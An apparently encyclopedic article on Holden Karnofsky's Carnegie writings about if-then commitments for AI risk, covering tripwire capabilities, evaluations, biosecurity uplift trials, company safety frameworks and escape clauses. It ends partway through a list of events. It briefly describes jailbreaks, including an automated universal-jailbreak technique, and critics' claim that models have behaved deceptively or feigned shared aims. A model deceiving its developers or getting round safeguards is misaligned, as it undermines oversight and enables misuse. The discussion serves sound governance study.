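# Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment writings on if-then commitments for AI risk

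## What Karnofsky wrote at Carnegie, and why

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent most of his career in philanthropy, made the case for such promises in four pieces for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute, between September 2024 and January 2025. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the example that if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. He calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire.

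Three technical terms come up throughout, and all of them matter to the weapons example. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, used here to judge how near the model is to a tripwire. Without a good evaluation, the developer cannot tell whether it must act on its commitment. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it breaks its own rules. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 a jailbreak could still get a model to cooperate with nearly any task. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its restrictions, so making a model jailbreak-proof would not prevent misuse if someone stole its weights.

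### From philanthropy to Carnegie

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, which he ran as chief executive and later co-chief executive. The Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists Open Philanthropy among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015.

In 2023 he turned from funding such work to doing some of it. He collaborated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that then went by the name ARC Evals, on a proposal for what it called responsible scaling policies. Under the scheme in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published that September, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go further until those protections improve. METR wanted each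 policy to have five components:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- protections, meaning the measures needed to contain catastrophic risks;
- evaluation, meaning procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, meaning readiness to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot quickly catch up;
- accountability, meaning ways for others to verify that the company keeps its word and does not rush or hide changes to the policy.

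METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky also privately encouraged companies to adopt such policies.

Much of the proposal's appeal was that people who disagreed about AI's dangers could support it. Those who expect AI to become extremely dangerous could accept it because it would halt development when the danger appeared, and those who think the worry premature could accept it because, if they are right, it would require little beyond the testing. METR noted in a parenthesis that this depends on the evaluations being accurate enough. It also said that voluntary commitments alone would not contain the risks. Some readers feared that METR was offering company policies in place of regulation, so in October 2023 it edited the page to clarify that it was not.

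Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for Carnegie on 29 April 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the post announcing the move, he wrote that he no longer had much to do with grantmaking, and that confusion about this was a serious problem for someone who used to oversee it. He wanted to get away from the power a funder has over the people around him. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

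At Carnegie, he could reach readers outside the circles already concerned with AI risk, including many who knew international affairs. His work would hardly change. He planned to study which capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch early signs of those capabilities, and which protections would make them safe to handle.

### The term and the company frameworks

Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitments" to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper that appeared a month after METR's proposal. The paper called on major AI companies to promptly set out the specific safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems. It said the commitments should be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and that regulators should draw on the best of them when writing standards for every company.

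That paper presented the commitments as a stopgap to "bridge the time until regulations are complete". The same passage said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities. Karnofsky's formula, like METR's before it, includes the possibility of delay in the commitment itself. He too expected regulation to follow, and thought it should be stricter than the rules companies would choose for themselves.

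When his first Carnegie paper came out, three companies had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind. Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. They differed in construction:

- Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels applied to more capable models.
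- OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop one further only if it was "high" or below.
- Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" and a range of possible safeguards, but did not yet say which safeguards went with which level. The company would decide case by case.

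All three provided for a pause if safeguards fell behind, although Google DeepMind allowed itself to add other protocols instead, such as more precise early-warning tests. All three also described their documents as preliminary.

Meanwhile, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to produce their own frameworks before the AI summit in Paris in early 2025. They included Meta, Mistral and xAI, prominent developers of models whose weights anyone can download. The commitments were based on thresholds for intolerable risk, which are looser than named capabilities, and each company could set its own. In the extreme case, a signatory would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

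*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the attempt to govern AI by thresholds to Seoul, which omits the 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI policies. But the promise made in Seoul did spread the idea well beyond the companies that had started it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described if-then commitments as a key part of the industry's safety frameworks and illustrated them with much the same weapons example that Karnofsky had used.

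### The four pieces and the author's interests

Karnofsky's Carnegie writings on the subject appeared within four months:

- *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (13 September 2024) is a primer. It works through a single commitment, on chemical and biological weapons, and then takes up the limits of the approach.
- *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (10 December 2024) proposes criteria for choosing tripwires and six candidates, with ideas for testing each.
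- *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (16 December 2024) argues for putting out imperfect safety practices early and revising them often.
- *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (6 January 2025) reviews how quickly AI systems had been overtaking the tests meant to measure them.

In the three pieces from 2024, Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The main text of the January 2025 article has no such statement, though Carnegie's profile of him includes one. The omission matters because companies that sell AI stand to gain when readers believe that its abilities are growing fast.

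His wife is Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Under the post about his move, one reader guessed that few people stood to lose more money from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to divest fully. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried voting rights that mattered for Anthropic's governance, and that he could not claim impartiality while married to the company's president, whether or not she held equity. He added that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost all the measures he advocated would lower the value of the shares if they affected it at all, though he did not expect this to reassure everybody.

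His last point has some merit, because a commitment that delays a product costs the company money. But Anthropic had published the first such policy, and it would gain if its competitors adopted a similar one or the law required one. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

### AI without stable limits

The January 2025 article came last, but it states the problem that the other three pieces try to address. Karnofsky begins by asking what mental tasks humans can do that AI systems cannot. Until about 2015, this was easy to answer. In 1994 the linguist Steven Pinker wrote that the lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", meaning that machines failed at things any four-year-old can do. Karnofsky follows three such skills.

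The first is recognizing objects in photographs. In the 2010 ImageNet challenge, the best system mislabelled 28.2 percent of the images, while two human annotators got 5.1 and 12 percent wrong. AlexNet brought a large improvement in 2012, and by 2015 the best AI did better than the more accurate annotator. In speech recognition, the leading systems of 2011 had error rates above 15 percent on a standard set of recorded phone calls, compared with 5 to 6 percent for people. Later systems closed the gap in 2016 and 2017.

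Progress in language took longer. A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," for example, the reader must work out what "it" refers to. A 2016 contest offered a cash prize to any system that could answer 90 percent of such questions correctly, and the best entrant barely beat chance. Systems reached 90 percent by 2019, but researchers suspected that they were exploiting quirks in the questions and built a harder set, WinoGrande, that filtered out many of these quirks. People scored 94 percent on WinoGrande and the best AI methods scored between 59 and 74 percent, but in 2022 a language model scored 96.1 percent.

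Newer tests asked for far more and lasted for less time, as Karnofsky's dates show:

| Test | What it measures | Time until AI matched or beat the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard Hub 5'00 | Transcribing phone calls | 17 years (2000 to 2017) |
| Winograd schemas, then WinoGrande | Resolving ambiguous sentences | About 11 years (to 2022) |
| ImageNet challenge | Naming objects in photographs | 5 years (2010 to 2015) |
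| SuperGLUE | General language understanding | 2 years |
| GPQA | Expert-level science questions | Under 1 year |

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Skilled outsiders got 34 percent, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average. Four months after publication, an AI scored 59.5 percent, and OpenAI's o1 model later clearly beat the experts.

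Predictions of AI progress were also too low. The researchers who introduced MATH, a set of competition problems, expected that AI would need new kinds of breakthroughs to reach human level. Soon afterwards, scores rose far above even the highest prediction from a group of specialized forecasters, with only minor adjustments to existing methods. An economics professor bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably earn an A on his exam before 2029, and conceded three months later.

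Karnofsky also looked for tasks that remained hard for AI. Of 21 benchmarks in Stanford's AI Index Report, AI was at or near human level on eight, and ten had no human score to compare with. AI clearly lagged behind humans on the other three. Two of those measured models' tendency to make things up. The third, SWE-bench, tests whether a model can solve real problems from software projects by editing the code. No model in the Stanford report solved more than 5 percent of them. About a year later, the best scores were 22 percent on the full benchmark and just over half on a smaller, cleaned-up version. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the best result had risen from 2 percent to around 25. These figures are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

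Karnofsky acknowledges that a benchmark can prove little. Its questions may be flawed, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has argued about WinoGrande. "Human level" can be a rough measure, and for ImageNet it was based on two people. A system that labels well-lit photographs may still fail in poor light. His most awkward caveat is that researchers tend to design tests that are neither easy nor out of reach for the systems of the day, so one should expect rapid gains on them whatever the wider state of AI.

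Selection can explain why tests stop being useful, but it less easily explains why tests that stretch human experts would do so sooner than tests that almost anyone can pass. The argument rests mostly on this contrast. Karnofsky adds evidence from outside the laboratory, such as driverless taxis and a working paper that found Americans adopting generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. Fast adoption shows that a product is useful to many people, but it is little evidence of whether the product can match an expert.

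It is less clear how surprising AI progress remained after he wrote. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's predictions with the year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the outcome was 40.7. On the cleaned-up SWE-bench, forecasters expected 88 percent, but the best model reached 80.9. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 62 percent, and the outcome was 82. People who had learned to expect fast progress could thus foresee much of it a year ahead, but their largest error was an underestimate in a field where the risks are serious.

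Karnofsky concludes that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limits it once had. If a human expert can do a task through a computer, he thinks there is a good chance that an AI will be able to do it in the coming years. He grants that current models had odd weaknesses, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but thinks policy can't safely rely on them. The possible dangers include automated cyberattacks, the spread of expertise in chemical and biological weapons, and sudden shifts in power between countries as research speeds up. Nobody could observe these dangers in January 2025, but any of them might matter soon.

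None of the scores shows that a model could cause such harm, since answering a hard chemistry question is very different from guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. But the record does weaken confidence that a given ability is far off. This is difficult for regulators, who usually work with risks they already understand. If they wait to understand these risks, the danger may arrive first, but legislating now would mean writing rules for technology that does not exist. Karnofsky offers if-then commitments as one way to address this problem, without insisting that they will work. Their advantage is that people don't have to agree on when a capability will arrive, as long as they can agree on what it would look like and how to recognize it.

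## The "if": which AI capabilities should trigger a commitment, and how to test for them

A promise to act when a model can help someone build a weapon of mass destruction is hard to apply unless we know how much help, for whom, and with what chance of success. In the September paper, Karnofsky specifies these for one case. The person has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, perhaps six months and $50,000, but no deep expertise. A model has crossed the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He gives anything above 10 percent as an example of a substantial chance.

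The worry is that AI could increase the number of people able to make such a weapon. Few people have the skills now, and very few of those want to. A source relatively worried about the risk gave the US Congress an estimate that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from its published genome. A model that could replace an expert adviser would offer the same help to everyone who used it. This assumes that remote advice is enough, and Karnofsky notes that experts disagree about how easily a skilled person could make a biological weapon at all. Even with excellent advice, a novice might still fail if governments controlled materials and DNA synthesis tightly enough.

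The companies had used vaguer terms. OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for people with basic training in a relevant field, and Google DeepMind's to "significantly enabling" a non-expert. Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model met either description. Anthropic later adopted a similar phrase, "significantly help", for people with basic technical backgrounds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at 25 percent on defining thresholds in numbers.

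### Five criteria and a cost-benefit rule

Companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky did not hold this against them, since a thorough justification might have taken years. In the December sketch, Karnofsky proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

1. It fits a plausible threat. If developers widely deployed a model with this capability and took no special precautions, society would face a risk beyond those it already faces.
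2. Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. If a quick, cheap measure would do, the developer can simply take it as soon as the risk seems plausible.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high.
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of a limit eval, his name for the hardest test of a capability that someone could in principle run and use for decisions.
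5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

For the third criterion, he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The principle is that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including what the public loses when a useful model is delayed or restricted.

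In an invented example, a model without safeguards would create a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected damage is $10 billion. Safeguards that cut the chance to 0.2 percent reduce the expected damage to $2 billion, saving $8 billion. If they cost $1 billion to build and the delay costs the public another $4 billion, they are worth having. If the original chance were only 0.5 percent and the safeguards cut it by the same proportion, they would save $4 billion and still cost $5 billion, so they would not be worth having.

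Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance when the event has never happened. Karnofsky accepts that judgement calls will always play a large role, but hopes forecasting panels, historical cases and explicit models will narrow the uncertainty. He compares these models to estimates of the social cost of carbon.

The estimate also has to allow for how people would respond. If criminals used a new model for fraud, banks might improve their fraud detection, perhaps with the same AI, before the losses became very large. Many worrying capabilities fail the third criterion for this reason.

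Karnofsky focused on capabilities that might come soon, so he mostly considered things that some human experts can already do, and asked what would happen if anyone could copy such an expert and run the copies at scale. He pictured an AI that works through a computer, as a remote employee does, which ruled out tasks such as spying in person. He also left out capabilities for which another tripwire would give early warning.

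### The six candidates

Karnofsky drew up his list after talking to company teams, the US and UK AI safety institutes and subject experts, and making rough damage estimates with collaborators. No one had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats, and he presented the list as a starting point for discussion.

| Tripwire | Reason for concern | Proposed limit eval | Karnofsky's view of the case |
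|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical or biological weapons: advising a non-expert as well as a human expert could | Many more people could make weapons that experts can already make | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model | Trillions of dollars in damage are plausible, judging by COVID-19 |
| Advanced chemical or biological weapons: bringing modest state programmes up to the level of a top team in 2023 | More states could develop such weapons secretly, raising the risk of war or accidental release | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally require the best experts | Damage could be significantly worse than from a natural pandemic |
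| State-level cyber operations: bringing a modest state programme level with the top intelligence services | Attacks on power and water plants, and theft of secrets or model weights | Cyber experts use the model to attempt difficult attacks on organizations that have agreed to take part | Plausible, but probably weaker than for some other tripwires |
| Vulnerability discovery: finding valuable new software flaws dramatically faster | Attackers could gain more flaws than defenders can fix | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and testers measure whether they find far more | Plausible, but probably weaker; damage could reach tens of billions of dollars a year |
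| Persuasion: changing far more minds or votes per dollar | Rule-breakers could gain an advantage in elections, or wealth could buy more political power | Experts design an AI-based campaign and compare it with conventional methods in a randomized experiment | Hard to quantify, but plausibly serious enough |
| AI research: doing the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up progress | Other dangers could arrive before safeguards, and a small lead could become a decisive one | Models attempt real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress | Speculative and highly debatable, but with extreme stakes |

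The test for advanced weapons has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Vulnerability discovery needs a different kind of test because the concern is a model that far surpasses human experts, so testers have no human performance to compare it with.

Crossing a tripwire would not always mean restricting access to the model. If AI became very persuasive, Karnofsky thought it might be best to let everyone use it for persuasion, since a ban would favour people willing to break it. A model that is good at cyberattacks might help defenders as much as attackers, so he suggested studying both uses thoroughly before wide release.

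Karnofsky doubted the cyber tripwires partly because of the record of past attacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost an estimated $10 billion, but many years had no comparable attack, and the trend seemed to be downward. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a much larger figure for all cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On that estimate, a 20 percent increase would cost $100 billion a year. But this total covers a great many crimes, and Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were better suited to a few large disasters than to harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. The estimate is also very uncertain, since victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

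The cases that Karnofsky considered weaker were among the first to matter. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes cyber capabilities as advancing more dramatically than those in most other fields. Cyber operations take place entirely online, and coding skill is easier to train because developers can easily check whether code works. By contrast, political persuasion still requires an audience, and someone with good laboratory advice still needs to get the materials and do the physical work. Ranking capabilities by potential damage is therefore a poor way to decide which tripwire needs a working test first.

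### The ladder of tests

For the weapons tripwire, Karnofsky begins with an ideal experiment that nobody could run. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. One group would have the model, basic equipment and public sources such as textbooks, and a control group would have all of these except the model. The researchers would see whether the group with the model succeeded reasonably often and whether it did better than the control group.

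A safer version replaces the weapon with a harmless proxy that presents similar difficulties, and concentrates on the hardest steps, but it is still slow and expensive. A third option is to have human experts play a future AI, advising novices over a messaging service while a control group works without advice. This doesn't test any particular model, but it would identify the steps where advice helps most, and researchers could turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. If novices failed even with a real expert's advice, that could also undermine the whole scenario.

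The easiest tests to run ask a model questions about chemistry or biology, and most tests in 2024 were of this kind. If answering the questions is strictly easier than advising someone through the production of a weapon, a model that fails the test is unlikely to be able to give that advice. Passing is only weak evidence that a model can give it, because advising someone is so much harder than answering the questions.

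Failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers drew out the model's full abilities. Better prompts, further training or extra tools might let it succeed. A test can also overstate what a model can do, because the model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data. Companies had promised serious efforts to draw out their models' abilities, but no tester can be sure of having found the best method.

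Quick tests thus lose their value just as models become good enough to worry about. To prepare for this, Karnofsky proposed limit evals that developers could run within a year or so, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still pose little danger outside the laboratory, but developers would have no practical way to find out, so he argued that they should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. In the meantime, test designers can work back from a limit eval, writing quicker tests for the skills a model would need to pass it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) develops a similar idea, using lesser capabilities that come before a tripwire to make the thresholds easier to apply.

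With a safety buffer, the developer acts when tests suggest that a tripwire is near, before a model has clearly crossed it. Anthropic's original policy defined the buffer in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training. The company would test after every fourfold increase and aimed to have the alarm go off while a model was still about sixfold below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly escaped the alarm at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. The scheme works only if developers know roughly how much training separates a given test score from the dangerous capability. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's former employer, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that if-then commitments give them.

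### The weapons tripwire in practice

For a while, the easy-to-run tests were enough. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people and found that their answers about creating biological threats were at most slightly more accurate with GPT-4 than with the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers at RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI help.

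By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model posed a low risk of helping people acquire biological weapons. It had tested how much Claude Opus 4, released that month, helped people plan to acquire one, and had set a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant risk. The model fell short of that, but Epoch AI found the results confusing, according to *AI and Biological Risk: Forecasting Key Capability Thresholds*. Anthropic did not make clear where the fivefold figure came from or how much skill the participants had. The control group scored 25 percent, so a fivefold improvement would be 125 percent, which implies that the scale ran past 100 percent. This made it hard to tell how reassuring a result below the threshold was. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, stricter protections against misuse and theft, in the same month.

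Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. This left the company in a grey zone, still unable to make a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic had supported an extensive wet-lab trial (one in a physical laboratory), but described the results as ambiguous and said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

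The announcement does not describe the trial. It may be the one reported six days earlier by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked useful answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. They were trained only in safety and in using AI, and had to work out themselves which materials they needed.

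Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

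This is close to the second rung of Karnofsky's ladder, and the answer to both of his questions was no. Few novices succeeded, and those with AI did not clearly do better. But eight weeks is much less than six months, and with only nine completions the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models that their developers had since improved. Slow tests have the opposite weakness to quick ones, in that novices' failure becomes less reassuring with every new release. Success with the mid-2025 models would have remained alarming, because later models would presumably help at least as much.

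Tests on a computer suggest the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well. The laboratory trial is a closer test of the tripwire, because making a weapon takes physical work. But if clumsy use explains part of the gap between the two results, the gap could narrow as people gain practice, even without better models.

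Later results have not settled the matter. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's risk categories, lists the threshold for known weapons as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that could save even experts substantial time. But "likely" leaves room for doubt, and a model that saves experts time may not make novices capable.

In November 2026, the developer Reflection concluded that neither its model Beam nor Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, gave novices material help in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each novice used one of the two models and did no laboratory work. The sample was too small to rule out much, and it included a significant outlier. Karnofsky's control group, by contrast, has no AI at all. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can show whether releasing Beam would add to the existing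 danger, but it can't show whether Beam is over the tripwire, because both models could be over it and help equally. Reflection's wet-lab trials, for more capable models, were at an early stage.

All these studies concern biology, although the tripwire also covers chemical weapons. *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam, or Already Over the Red Line* criticizes companies for ignoring the chemical part of their own thresholds. The post also notes that even in biology, no clean public measurement shows when a model began giving novices dangerous help.

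### Have the conditions already come true?

Some critics think developers crossed the important lines some time ago and carried on. Suppose that in 2020 someone had promised to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that look like both. The critics therefore call for retroactive if-then commitments, under which developers would act as if they had made such promises and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the safeguards are in place. In their view, developers should hold back when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it has strictly met each condition.

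By Karnofsky's criteria, these conditions would make poor tripwires. Deception is a behavior, and a weak model can deceive its testers without being able to do $10 billion of damage. It becomes a serious threat when combined with other abilities, and Karnofsky does mention planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible further tripwires. People choosing tripwires in 2020 might also have chosen badly, since AI has now passed many tests that once seemed to require human intelligence, and no catastrophe followed. His formula also doesn't require a pause when the safeguards are ready. In the one case where Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, it put its safeguards in place and released the model.

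The critics have a stronger point about developers raising the bar for what counts as dangerous. When models began to pass the quick biology tests, it made sense to look for harder ones, because the quick tests could never have shown that a model was dangerous. But a developer can keep doing this indefinitely, especially if its threshold is a phrase like "significantly help" and each new trial is out of date by the time it ends. Karnofsky's rule for limit evals would eventually stop this, because a model that passed the hardest practical test would count as dangerous until someone showed otherwise. For the rule to work, the developer has to name the test and the passing score before it sees the results.

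## The "then": safeguards, delay, exceptions and the route to law

In Karnofsky's worked example, a developer whose model crosses the weapons tripwire may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting help with a weapon, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer can't do both, it should not release the model or even keep a copy. In practice, this probably means pausing development once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

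To stop users from getting dangerous help, developers can train the model to refuse, have another AI watch for harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Removal is hard because developers may not find all the relevant text in the training data, and deleting it may make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. If they discover the dangerous knowledge after training, they may have to train the model again at great expense. Karnofsky suggests testing the safeguards by red-teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to get the dangerous help and approves the safeguards only if it fails.

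Security for model weights is harder to define, because one weak point can undo all the other measures. Karnofsky points to guidelines from the research organization RAND, which set out the protection needed against different kinds of attacker. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both drew on them.

### What Anthropic achieved under ASL-3

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 closely resemble those in the example. The original policy required the company to make it unlikely that attackers without state backing could steal the model weights, and to make theft expensive for states. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, gave an assessment in February 2026 that was not especially flattering, despite his obvious interest in the result.

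Karnofsky thought that the policy had led Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak for the few uses it most feared than it would have otherwise. Much of the improvement came from classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous content. Researchers prioritized them largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Using them in a product then took work from many departments. Engineers had to keep them fast and cheap, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners offering Anthropic's models had to run the same checks. A public goal with the leadership's support made it easier to get help from busy people. Even so, he was unsure that the result was worth the effort.

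Jailbreaks also remained possible. In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, against the best-defended systems. The novice in Karnofsky's example probably could not develop such an attack, but might get one from someone who had developed it.

The results on security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work, especially egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the company's systems and so make it harder to copy out files as large as model weights. Karnofsky considered the controls a reasonable bet, but worried that Anthropic had neglected duller measures that would help against many kinds of attack.

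People also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, which Karnofsky thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it excluded such insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the bandwidth controls. Anyone checking whether Anthropic had kept its commitment would first have had to determine which interpretation was correct.

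### Models with public weights

Neither safeguard works for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove its refusals and run it without classifiers. Karnofsky saw a case for promising never to publish the weights of a model that crosses the weapons tripwire, but he left the question open. Public weights let many more people build on a model and let researchers study its risks without depending on a company for access. A risk might therefore be large enough to justify safeguards on a closed model but too small to justify giving up these benefits. He hoped if-then commitments would at least move the debate from whether open models are good or bad to which capabilities are too dangerous to publish.

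Safeguards on closed models may also gain little time. In 2026, AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since. But if the gap stays the same, a closed model's developer has about half a year before others can download a model of similar ability.

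Filtering the training data might let developers publish weights more safely. AISI tested this on open models that work with proteins and found that it effectively removed the targeted abilities, but that further training might restore them.

### Delay and its exceptions

A duty to delay can backfire, because careless developers may end up with the most capable models if they rush ahead while careful ones wait. METR and Karnofsky both addressed this problem with an escape clause that lets a company stop keeping its commitment in such a race. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, has a narrower exception.

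| Version | When it applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptably high risks, and the company has exhausted other ways to prevent them | Continue scaling | Tell employees, the board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe, and keep working with governments to limit scaling by everyone |
| Karnofsky | A developer that does not keep the commitments is close to building more capable models | Stop keeping its commitments | None in his short wording |
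| OpenAI | Another developer builds or releases a model at one of OpenAI's danger thresholds without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this | Adjust the safeguards it requires | Avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |

Karnofsky's short wording would let a company drop its promises just because a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. He meant the wording as an illustration, and quoted stricter language from METR in a note. METR's conditions would make the clause embarrassing to use, because a company would have to say that its own models posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. But a company that was unsure whether its models were that dangerous could not honestly say so, however worried it was.

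Karnofsky hoped nobody would need an escape clause soon, because a few developers interested in if-then commitments seemed likely to build the next generation of leading models. In the long run, he did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". He also expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper, so that developers who had made no commitments would have them too. He therefore thought the approach would need regulation and probably international coordination. Better security would also help, since a careless developer can catch up by stealing a careful developer's model weights.

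### OpenAI's "Critical" model

In 2024, Karnofsky read OpenAI's first framework as requiring a pause in further development of any model with "critical" capabilities. The 2025 version still requires a halt, but only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

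Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume work once it had written the standard. But other parts of the framework also require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. A group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards meet that requirement, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI had to apply these rules in the summer of 2026, when it was developing a model called Astra:

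- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
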